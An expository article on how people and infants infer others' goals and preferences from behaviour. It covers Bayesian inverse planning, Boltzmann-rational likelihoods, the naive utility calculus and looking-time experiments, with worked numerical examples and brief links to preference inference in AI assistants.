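# How people infer others' goals cheaply, and what AI preference inference can borrow

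## What it takes to infer a goal from behaviour

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to bring about from what they do. Psychologists treat it as part of theory of mind, the broader ability to reason about other people's mental states, and most adults do it routinely without noticing. When a friend gets up from the couch and walks to the kitchen, an observer might guess that they want a snack or some tea. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to pose a puzzle. A person's possible goals have no obvious limit, yet observers think of a few plausible ones within moments and then drop those that no longer fit. Computer scientists face the same problem when they build assistants, because users seldom say everything they want.

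Heider and Simmel (1944) reported the classic demonstration in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that worked like a door. The shapes had no faces. Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometric terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings (people in most cases, birds in two), and 19 women told a connected story.

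A second group of 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people, and then answered questions about them. Their answers largely agreed. For example, 33 of the 36 wrote that the disc went into the house because it was hiding, frightened or getting away from the fight between the triangles. When a third group saw the film in reverse, nearly all of them still described human actions, but their stories differed much more from one another. So the agreement probably came from the order and timing of the movements, not just from a general readiness to tell stories about shapes.

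Heider and Simmel's film is evidence that people attribute goals readily and in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about speed, since the women who watched it saw everything twice and had unlimited time to write. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a retest some 75 years later, showed 66 viewers 32 new videos, each 13 to 23 seconds long. Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, report that even these short clips could convey rich stories, including ones unrelated to conflict. Heider and Simmel said they were not testing whether viewers were correct, and cardboard triangles have no real goal to be correct about. Measuring accuracy requires a setting with a right answer, such as the game Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, in which someone stacks lettered blocks and the viewer guesses the word.

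### Goals, beliefs, preferences and reward functions

A goal is a state or outcome that an agent (a person, animal, robot or anything else that acts) is trying to bring about in one episode of behaviour. For example, someone's goal this evening might be a hot mug of tea. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. Observers need to consider both, because the same goal can lead to different behaviour under different beliefs. Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, describes waiting in a coffee shop for a friend who does not come. She may have lost track of time or got the date wrong. But once you learn that the shop has a second branch next to her office, the most likely explanation is that she went there, intending to meet as planned but believing it was the right branch. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative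 attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, use the word mentalising for explaining behaviour in terms of mental states.

A preference is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others across many episodes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, similarly distinguish general preferences, which apply across situations, from goals, which arise anew in each one. Someone who nearly always prefers coffee may still make tea tonight because a guest asked for it or the coffee has run out. An observer who watches her fill the kettle and reach for the tea can be quite sure of her goal but should conclude little about her preference. Jara-Ettinger gives the related example of a person fetching coffee, whose trip may reflect a taste for coffee, the company of friends, and a meeting that rules out the better shop further away. An observer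 cannot tell from the walk alone how many such considerations were involved.

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the agent. Goals are easy to express this way. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, every move has a small negative reward until the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest route. Reward functions can also express much more than a single destination, such as how much the agent prefers tea to coffee and how far it would walk for either. Researchers have not settled on which everyday psychological concept a reward function corresponds to. Jara-Ettinger notes that some have read reward functions as goals, others as desires or as intentions tied to a context. The differences matter in practice because a system can correctly identify a person's goal on one evening and still have almost no information about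 the preferences behind their choices over a year.

An observer also needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce their actions. Without one, behaviour is not evidence of any goal. Opening the fridge is evidence of wanting a snack only if the observer assumes that people who want food tend to go where they think food is.

### Bayes' rule in a kitchen

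The standard way to set out the inference is Bayes' rule, which combines how probable a goal was beforehand with how well it accounts for what the person did. In symbols:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

The vertical bar means "given". P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would act this way. P(goal | actions) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the actions. The divisor, P(actions), is the same for every goal and only makes the posteriors add up to one. Baker and colleagues also include the environment in the formula, because what a person is likely to do depends on where the walls and doors are.

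The example of the friend can be worked through with invented numbers and only two possible goals. Six in ten of her evening trips to the kitchen are for tea, and four in ten are for a snack. She would walk to the kitchen in either case, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior is the same as the prior. She then opens the fridge, which she does first on 70% of her snack trips but on only 20% of her tea trips, when she wants milk.

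| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of opening the fridge | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Snack | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.7 |

The two products add up to 0.40, and dividing each of them by 0.40 gives the last column. One glimpse of a fridge door has turned tea from the favourite into the outsider. (The likelihoods add up to 0.9, not to one, and there is no reason why they should add up to anything in particular. Each describes a different kind of trip.)

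Now she takes out the milk. The posterior from the first step becomes the prior for the second. If she takes out milk on 80% of tea trips that start at the fridge and 10% of snack trips that start there, multiplying by the priors gives 0.24 for tea and 0.07 for a snack, and the probability of tea rises back to about 0.77. An observer can update the guess this way after every movement without starting over.

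The example leaves out two difficulties. The first is that Bayes' rule compares possible goals but doesn't generate them. If the friend came to the kitchen for medicine that she keeps in the fridge, the calculation would still divide all the probability between tea and a snack, because those were the only goals on the list. The second is how to get the likelihoods. An observer who has watched a friend make tea for years might simply remember how often she goes to the fridge, but people also interpret the behaviour of strangers in places they have never seen. For that they need a general principle that supplies likelihoods in new situations, and the usual candidate is that people act more or less efficiently towards their goals.

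### Planning, forwards and backwards

Planning starts from a goal and a description of the surroundings and produces a series of actions. Goal inference runs the other way, which is why Baker and colleagues call their account inverse planning. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes inverse planning as inferring a goal from a plan. Baker and colleagues compare this with vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of what computer graphics does. Vision is the harder problem because many different scenes could have produced the same image. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, meaning that the data do not fix a single answer.

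The same behaviour can fit several goals. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where she was going. She may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. Or she may be heading for the same place as before, but erratically. All three explanations fit what the observer saw, so the observer has to choose between them using prior knowledge of the kinds of goals people have and how often those goals change.

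Inferring a goal also requires planning. To judge how likely the woman's turn would be if she were trying to catch a bus, an observer has to work out what someone trying to catch that bus would do at that spot. Exact inference repeats this small planning problem for every candidate goal, and there can be many. In the block-stacking game of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words, and a kitchen allows far more possible goals.

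Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model predicts what people will do from assumptions about their beliefs, goals and desires. An inverse model infers those mental states from what people did, and it can use a forward model of human behaviour as one of its parts. Ho and Griffiths write that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour that is ready to plug into a control system, and they have to answer that no such model exists. Anyone who builds an inverse model therefore has to choose an approximation of how people behave, and errors in that approximation cause errors in the inferred goals.

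Machine learning researchers call the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns to act so as to maximise reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell set out the problem for an agent whose behaviour is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted the reward function because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A machine that has inferred a driver's goal can plan new movements on a new road, where one that only copies the driver's movements may fail. Ramachandran and Amir used Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution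 over reward functions. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as program code, which people can read and check. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes everyday theory of mind as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Three senses of "cheap"

People seem to infer goals cheaply, which could mean that they need few observations, little computation, or little supervision (examples that someone has labelled with the right answer). A method can need very little of one of these and a lot of another.

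A method that infers a goal from very little evidence can still need a lot of computation. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how people read a single still picture. In one example, a small figure stands next to a green key, and viewers infer that it wants the key in order to reach a blue gem behind a locked door. An earlier computer model also made humanlike judgements from single pictures, but it did so by imagining complete routes at random and discarding those that did not pass through the pictured position. In a seven-by-seven grid, it used over 300,000 imagined routes for each candidate goal. Chandra and colleagues reached comparable quality from the same evidence with 10, reducing the computation by a factor of about 30,000.

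Some methods of inferring goals also need a lot of supervision, in the form of labelled examples. Jara-Ettinger points out that inverting a model of planning takes a great deal of computation, while a neural network trained to go straight from actions to goals is fast once trained. By his account, though, the best system of the late 2010s needed 32 million training examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. A baby who learned the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day. Babies get no such labels, although they do get a lot of experience from watching people during those months.

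An assistant that serves many users has to infer their goals from few observations, with little computation and little supervision. A new user may have typed only one sentence or made two edits, and help that arrives fifty actions later is not much use. The assistant must also repeat the inference for each user whenever something changes, and finish before the person has moved on, which limits how much computation it can use. Zhi-Xuan's *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* reports a system that infers goals faster than real time among hundreds of possibilities, so this speed is achievable, at least where a programmer can write down the possible actions and their effects. Supervision may be the hardest of the three to reduce. Records of behaviour are plentiful, but they rarely include what the person was trying to do. Either the user has to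 supply that label, which takes effort the assistant was meant to save, or a stranger has to guess it from the same behaviour.

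## Inferring goals by assuming efficient action

Inverse planning derives its likelihoods from the assumption that people tend to choose actions that achieve their goals efficiently, given what they believe. In their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues call this the principle of rationality, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and even infants seem to hold some version of it. The assumption lets an observer infer a person's goal without a record of their past behaviour or labelled examples, but it doesn't reduce the computation required.

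### From path lengths to probabilities

The observer starts with a set of goals the agent might have and a prior probability for each. A planner then computes the cost-to-goal, Q(s, a, g), for each available action a and goal g. This is the cost of the best remaining plan for g after the agent takes action a in situation s, where s is the situation as the agent believes it to be. In a maze, the cost-to-goal is roughly the length of the remaining path.

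If agents always took the cheapest action, a single wasted step would rule out a goal completely. Modellers therefore use a softer rule and assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, choosing better actions more often, with a probability that rises exponentially as the cost falls. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the rule in essentially this form:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′, g))

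The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ the agent could have taken, so the probabilities add to one. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent chooses efficient actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the most efficient action.

These likelihoods go into Bayes' rule as in the kitchen example. If the goal stays the same throughout, the rule for T actions is:

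P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose an agent can step left or right, and goals A and B are equally probable at the start. A left step would leave 4 units of path to A and 5 to B, and a right step would leave 5 to A and 4 to B. With β = 1, an agent heading for A steps left with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵), which is 0.73, and an agent heading for B does so with probability 0.27. Because the priors are equal, A has a posterior of 0.73 after one left step. If the next choice has the same one-unit differences and the agent steps left again, the two steps together have probability 0.73 × 0.73 under A and 0.27 × 0.27 under B, which raises the probability of A to 0.88. Only the differences in path length matter, so the result would be the same with 40 and 41 units to go.

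Each such step multiplies the odds on A by e^β, so the value of β determines how much an observer should conclude from a step or two:

| β | Probability of A after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

An observer who assumes a high β needs very few observations, but will also be confidently wrong when the agent simply makes a mistake.

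### Aliens in mazes

In 2009 Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation. They told 16 participants that scientists had filmed members of an intelligent alien species, each on its way to a goal. Each of the 99 animations showed an alien as a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C and a wall in the way. The animation paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The models gave a penalty of 1 for a straight move, √2 for a diagonal move and 1 for standing still, so a rational alien kept moving.

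Some of the walls had a gap. When the wall was solid, an alien going around it could equally well have been heading for A in the upper right corner or B in the lower right, and participants rated the two about the same. When there was a gap, going through it would have been a shorter way to B, and participants who saw an alien take the same path around the wall gave B a much lower rating. The likelihood of a movement given a goal depends on what the agent could have done instead, and people evidently took this into account.

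Baker and colleagues compared four models. The first assumed that the agent had a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed a stop at a subgoal before the final goal. The fourth, a heading heuristic, assumed that the agent wants whatever it has most recently moved towards. The researchers ran two further experiments. In one, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal and then predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average answers, where 1 is a perfect match, for trials the researchers had not used to set the models' parameters.

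| Model | Current goal | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heading heuristic did almost as well as the best model. Most of the animations showed an alien moving steadily towards one goal, so its last move was enough to identify the goal. The difference came from a few trials where the last few moves suited A and B equally but the alien had earlier gone around a wall with a gap. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equal. This is good evidence that people use the whole path. It is weaker evidence about whether they plan, because Baker and colleagues built the heuristic as a special case of the changing-goal model, in which the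 goal may change after every step. The heuristic therefore uses the same planner and differs only in ignoring earlier moves.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best with β = 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as noise. The changing-goal model could explain detours as changes of mind, and its best β was 2. The fitted β therefore reflects both how noisy the agent is and what the rest of the model leaves out.

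### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The maze models assumed that the agent could see everything. In 2017 Baker and colleagues removed this assumption. In their scenario, a hungry student leaves his office to get lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but it has parking spots for only two of them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns around and goes back to the Korean truck.

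Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. If he liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck. If he liked Lebanese food best, he would not have turned back. And if he wanted Mexican food but was sure the far spot was empty, he would have wasted effort by walking there. A desire and a belief together explain his path: he likes Mexican food best and thought the truck was probably there. His return also shows that he likes Korean food more than Lebanese.

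Neither the desire nor the belief explains the walk without the other, so the observer has to infer them jointly, by assigning a probability to each combination. For a single action A, the model's version of Bayes' rule is:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The last factor is the prior over the student's initial belief B₀, his desires D and the situation S. P(V | S) is the probability of what he sees, V, which depends on where he stands and what blocks his view. P(B₁ | V, B₀) describes how seeing V changes his belief from B₀ to B₁. P(A | B₁, D) is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to a planner that allows for uncertainty about the world. To infer desires alone, the observer adds up the probabilities of all combinations with the same desires.

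In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of such scenes and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. In the second, 176 people online saw 19 paths through a building with three food carts, but could not see which cart was where. They knew that the agent liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. When the agent looked north, went west and then came back to the north, people mostly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. The Afghani cart must have been closed, or he would have stayed there.

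Baker and colleagues tested three alternatives to the full model. Two were modified versions of it, one assuming that the agent always knows the true state of the world and the other that movement takes no effort. The third was a cue-based model that didn't represent planning or belief. It calculated ratings directly from features of the agent's motion, such as moving towards or away from an option, using weights that the researchers fitted to participants' answers.

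| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Movement costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue-based model matched people's judgements of belief as well as the full model did. However, its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and it did worst of all on desires. It also needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second. The full model, by contrast, used the same few principles to produce reasonable answers to all three questions.

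Two details limit what the first experiment can show. The researchers generated 78 scenarios but left out five in which the agent's path was inconsistent with rational action, so the results don't show how people interpret irrational behaviour. The remaining 73 scenarios fell into seven broad types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Within a type, people's ratings of desire hardly varied, and the model didn't reliably predict the variation there was. The correlation of 0.91 for desires is therefore closer to evidence of seven successful predictions than of 73.

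### What a costly choice reveals

The model with free movement did badly because people use effort as evidence. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, built this idea into a general account of everyday psychology. They propose that people, from early in life, assume that others choose whatever gives them the highest utility:

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the actions

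An agent who follows this rule does nothing if the cost of every available plan exceeds its reward. Because agents may misjudge their own rewards and costs, the account again uses a Boltzmann rule, this time for choosing whole plans. Agents are more likely to choose a plan the more valuable it is.

The more effort someone makes to get something, the more we learn about how much she wants it. Suppose an orange could be worth anywhere from 0 to 10 units of effort to her, and her only alternative is to go without. If the orange is within reach and takes 1 unit of effort to get, taking it shows only that it is worth more than 1 to her. If it is on a high shelf and takes 8 units, climbing for it shows that it is worth between 8 and 10. Refusals reveal more when the effort is small. If she won't reach for the orange, it is worth less than 1 to her, but if she won't climb for it, it could be worth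 anything up to 8.

Children make inferences of this kind by age five. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which a puppet chose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had picked each treat once, yet the children said it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers better than cookies and a second liked both equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, even though neither puppet had tried to climb.

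A weakness of the subtraction is that a single choice gives only one fact about two unknown quantities. The person who climbs for the orange may want it badly, or may enjoy climbing. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people start by assuming that others dislike the effort of acting and value the outcome, and consider other explanations when that one fails. They also stress that the calculus describes what people assume about others, and that real choices often depart from it. People who rely on it could therefore misread someone whose choices do not follow it.

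### Habits and relationships

People who know where they are going may still move inefficiently, for example because they limp or pace when nervous. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, proposed that observers measure efficiency against the way a particular agent usually moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and discounted them when working out its goal. In their second, participants explained what they saw in their own words. Whether they gave a superfluous movement a purpose depended more on how efficient it was for that agent than on the objective efficiency of the path.

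A single value of β can't capture an agent's habitual way of moving. If an agent always zigzags, the Boltzmann rule can only treat the zigzags as noise, which means lowering β and learning less from every step. An observer who has learned the habit can discount it and still learn a lot from a real change of direction. This requires some extra observation of each new person to learn how they usually move.

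Costs can also depend on who else is present. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added the discomfort of doing something too familiar with someone you hardly know. Two colleagues who buy one burrito could both bite into it, but most would rather look for a knife. The model treats the pair as a single planner whose costs are physical effort plus discomfort:

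discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, for example by sharing saliva. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 for fully formal to 1 for fully intimate, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. The observer can then infer either how much the two people wanted something or how close they are. If the observer knows that they are colleagues, biting into the same burrito suggests that they wanted it badly. If the observer doesn't know their relationship, the shared bites suggest that they are close, though less strongly if they were starving or the nearest knife to cut it with was far away.

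Chen and colleagues tested these predictions in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States, who read short stories about sharing things such as food, beds and secrets. For each story, a language model listed a few alternative actions and rated their risk and effort, which a programmer would otherwise have done by hand. The full model's predictions correlated with people's average changes of opinion at 0.987 to 0.991. When discomfort was removed from the model, its predictions hardly changed with the relationship. A version with only discomfort correctly treated risky sharing as a sign of intimacy, but didn't account for hunger or missing knives.

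Those correlations are very high partly because they compare averages over 16 stories, which removes most of the variation between stories. The researchers also adjusted how the model weighted the alternative actions after seeing its errors. A more demanding test used the weights for desire, effort and discomfort from the food stories to predict judgements about the other stories, and the correlation was still 0.977. That makes it unlikely that the model had merely captured how people feel about saliva. It is unclear whether the model would work equally well outside the United States, since cultures differ over which actions are too familiar.

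### What a close fit shows

All of these correlations involve averages over people, and an average can hide how individuals reason. If 12 of 16 participants were certain of goal A and the other four were certain of goal B, the average for A would be 0.75, the same as if all 16 had judged A 75% likely. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008) raised this problem about an earlier study, which had found that people's predictions of everyday quantities, such as how long a cake takes to bake, matched optimal Bayesian inference. That match was between the theory and a group, and Mozer and colleagues showed that averaging over individuals who use simple heuristics could produce it. The maze and food-truck results are likewise compatible with individuals who each use a rough shortcut.

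In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) objected more broadly that researchers can choose among many Bayesian models and many standards of what is optimal, often after seeing the data, and that the theory gives no principled way to choose. The 2009 maze study shows why this worry is reasonable. The changing-goal model fit best in two of the experiments and the subgoal model fit best in the third, and the best value of β for the best-fitting model ranged from 0.5 to 5.

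Baker and colleagues had a partial answer in the same paper. They calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using participants' ratings. In every experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the ratings. People may therefore have picked the kind of goal that suited what they were watching, as an ideal observer would. This makes the choice of model less arbitrary, but only among the four models the researchers had written. In *Relevant and Robust*, Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied directly to Marcus and Davis and defended probabilistic models as one promising way, among others, to describe higher-level thought.

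The modellers mainly reply that they don't claim to know the steps people follow. In 2017 Baker and colleagues called their theory computational-level, the vision scientist David Marr's term for a theory that describes what problem the mind solves and what answer it gives. An algorithmic theory describes the procedure. The researchers' program considered every combination of belief and desire at once, which would be impractical in a richer setting, and they did not suggest that people do the same. An observer of the hungry student could instead start with no view about his beliefs, infer what he likes from the whole walk, and then use that to work out what he must have expected to find.

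This is a fair reply, but it limits what the results can support. The failures of the reduced models are good evidence that people's judgements depend on effort, on what the agent could see, and on the routes it did not take, but much weaker evidence that anyone runs a planner for every possible goal. The experiments also don't establish whether observers use a theory of how rational agents behave or simply imagine what they would do themselves. In 2009, Baker and colleagues proposed testing this by recording how observers plan their own routes through a maze and checking whether those plans predict how they interpret someone else's.

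## What infants and young children assume about goals

The adults who judged aliens in mazes had watched other people for decades and could plan a route through a maze themselves. Either kind of experience might explain why they expected efficient action. Infants have watched people for only a few months and can't yet do most of what they see. If they already expect efficient action, that expectation requires far less experience than adults have.

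### Looking time as a measure of surprise

Infants can't rate goals on a scale, so researchers mostly measure how long infants look at events. In a typical experiment, a baby sits on a parent's lap and watches the same event repeatedly until the baby loses interest. The researchers then show two new versions of the event, one that fits an expectation the baby might have and one that violates it. Each showing continues until the baby looks away for about two seconds. If babies look longer at the version that violates the expectation, researchers take this as evidence that the babies had that expectation.

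Babies also look longer at anything visually new, which makes their looking times harder to interpret. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, describe the usual remedy, which is to make the surprising event look at least as familiar as the unsurprising one. If babies still look longer at the surprising event, the difference is hard to attribute to visual novelty.

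Woodward studied how infants interpret reaching in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (1998). Infants aged six and nine months watched a hand reach for and grasp one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In one test, the hand moved as before and so grasped the other toy. In the other test, it moved to the new position to grasp the same toy as before. Infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, even though the movement was familiar. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, take this to mean that infants understood the original reach as directed at a particular object. Studies of infants younger than about five months have given more mixed results.

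Gergely, Csibra and colleagues tested whether infants expect efficient action in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The barrier was then removed, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Infants in a control group, who had first seen the circle make the same jump with nothing in its way, did not look longer at the jump.

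Gergely and Csibra later called this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance ("teleological" means explaining something by the end it serves). The observer assumes that an action is an efficient way to bring about an outcome under the physical constraints of the situation, and can work out any one of these three from the other two. For example, someone who sees a detour and its destination can infer that something must be in the way. The stance doesn't require the observer to attribute beliefs or desires to anyone, because the constraints are those in the world as the infant sees it. So it isn't enough to explain the hungry student's walk around the building, which depended on what he believed.

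Liu's *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (2020) describes three experiments, with 20 six-month-olds in each, that tested whether infants in barrier studies know that some ways around an obstacle are better than others or have learned only that agents go around obstacles. In one, infants watched an animated character leap over tall barriers, and then a low barrier replaced the tall one. The infants looked longer when the character leapt as high as before than when it jumped just high enough. In another, the character first made its high leaps with no barrier present, so the infants had never seen it clear an obstacle. When a barrier then appeared, they still looked longer at the needlessly high leap, so they were not just extending a pattern they had learned from this character during the experiment.

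### Working out value from effort

The experiments with crackers and cookies showed that five-year-olds take effort into account when they judge what a puppet prefers. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants do too. In their first experiment, an animated character jumped over a low barrier to reach one target but turned back from a medium one. For a second target, it jumped the medium barrier and turned back from a high one. The character then stood between the two targets, with no barriers in the way, and repeatedly went to one of them.

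For each target, the character jumps one obstacle and refuses another, so infants can't judge its preference by counting how often it approaches each target. It also makes the same pleased sound before every jump, and all the jumps take equally long. But it will jump only a low obstacle for one target, refusing a medium one, while for the other it will jump a medium obstacle and refuse a high one. Subtracting effort from reward, as in the naïve utility calculus, then predicts that it should choose the second target when no obstacle blocks either.

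Infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had worked less hard to reach. The researchers repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness, and again with gaps of different width. Average looking times for the two choices were as follows:

| Obstacle | Infants | Chooses target it did less for | Chooses target it did more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
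| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The two experiments that followed the barrier experiment are the better test, because Liu and colleagues had predicted a direction only for those two and had preregistered the one with gaps. Using different obstacles also rules out several simple cues. For example, a jump across a wider gap goes no higher, so infants couldn't have relied on height alone.

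The researchers then built an inverse planning model in which agents weigh a goal's value against the physical effort of reaching it. The model could account for these results, Woodward's and those of the barrier studies. Versions that used path length instead of effort, or measured value by how often the agent chose a target, failed on at least some of the findings. Those failures are good evidence against the simpler versions, but the full model had only a modest number of results to match, and most of them show only which of two events infants looked at longer. An infant with the rule "agents go back to whatever they struggled for" would pass all three new experiments without calculating any utilities. That infant would still need an idea of struggling general enough to cover barriers, ramps and gaps. It is probably safer to conclude that infants have such an idea than that they calculate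 utilities.

Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants think of cost as felt effort, physical force or both. They tested only physical effort, and it is unknown whether ten-month-olds also treat risk or mental effort as costs.

### Preferences in early childhood

An observer of another person's choices also has to allow for tastes unlike their own. In *Early reasoning about desires* (1997), Repacholi and Gopnik offered children aged 14 and 18 months crackers and raw broccoli, and nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both, and for some of the children she acted delighted with the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers. When she held out her hand and asked for some food, the 18-month-olds in this group tended to give her broccoli, while the 14-month-olds tended to give her crackers, the food they liked themselves.

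*Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of other people* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010) describes an experiment in which children had to infer a preference without a facial expression that made it plain. Preschool children watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one kind out of a box. Depending on the group, that kind made up 100%, 50% or 18% of the toys in the box. The children then had to give the puppet a toy it would like. The rarer the chosen kind had been, the more often they gave the puppet another of that kind. In a related experiment, 20-month-olds also took account of the mix of toys in the box.

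This is sound statistics. A puppet reaching into a large box without looking would draw five toys of that kind every time if the box held nothing else, about once in 32 tries if half the toys were of that kind, and about once in 5,000 tries if 18% were. The same five actions are therefore no evidence of a preference in the first case and very strong evidence in the last. Their strength as evidence depends on what else the puppet could have taken, as with the gaps in the alien mazes.

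Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) showed in *The child as econometrician* that a single model could account for both kinds of result. They borrowed it from economists, who use it to estimate consumers' preferences from what they buy. In the model, an option's value depends on its features and how much the person likes them, and the person is Boltzmann-rational. The model could also explain the change between 14 and 18 months. Assuming that everyone likes the same things is simpler, so a sensible learner could start with that assumption and give it up after seeing enough people disagree.

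That explanation shows that the change could be a rational response to evidence, but it doesn't establish that children make this calculation. Other abilities also improve over the same four months. A 14-month-old may know that the experimenter wants broccoli and still find it hard to set aside her own preference.

### Goals or associations

Critics of the rich interpretation of these studies argue that infants may be responding to associations. In Woodward's study, the hand and one toy had appeared together many times, so a hand on the other toy was a new combination. That might attract an infant's attention even if the infant had no idea that the person wanted anything.

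Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, report evidence that is hard to explain this way. Nine-month-olds watched a red block approach the only object on the screen four times. For half of them, a wall stood in the direct route, so the block went around it. The other half saw the block follow the same curved path with no wall. A second object then appeared in the first one's place, and the first moved to the other side. Among infants who had seen the wall, 12 of 16 looked longer when the block went to the new object than when it went to the old one, compared with 7 of 16 in the group without a wall.

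Both groups had seen the block end up beside the same object equally often, so they should have associated the block with that object equally strongly. The groups differed in whether the detour they saw was efficient. The groups were small, but another 16 infants, who saw only a short wall, didn't look longer at the new goal either.

Hernik and Southgate's result also suggests that infants can carry an agent's goal over to a new situation without evidence of a preference. The infants who saw the wall expected the block to keep to its old goal even though it had never chosen between the two objects. Several earlier studies, by contrast, had found that infants show no expectation if the agent had only one object to approach. Researchers commonly explained this by saying that an agent with no alternative has not revealed what it would prefer if it had one.

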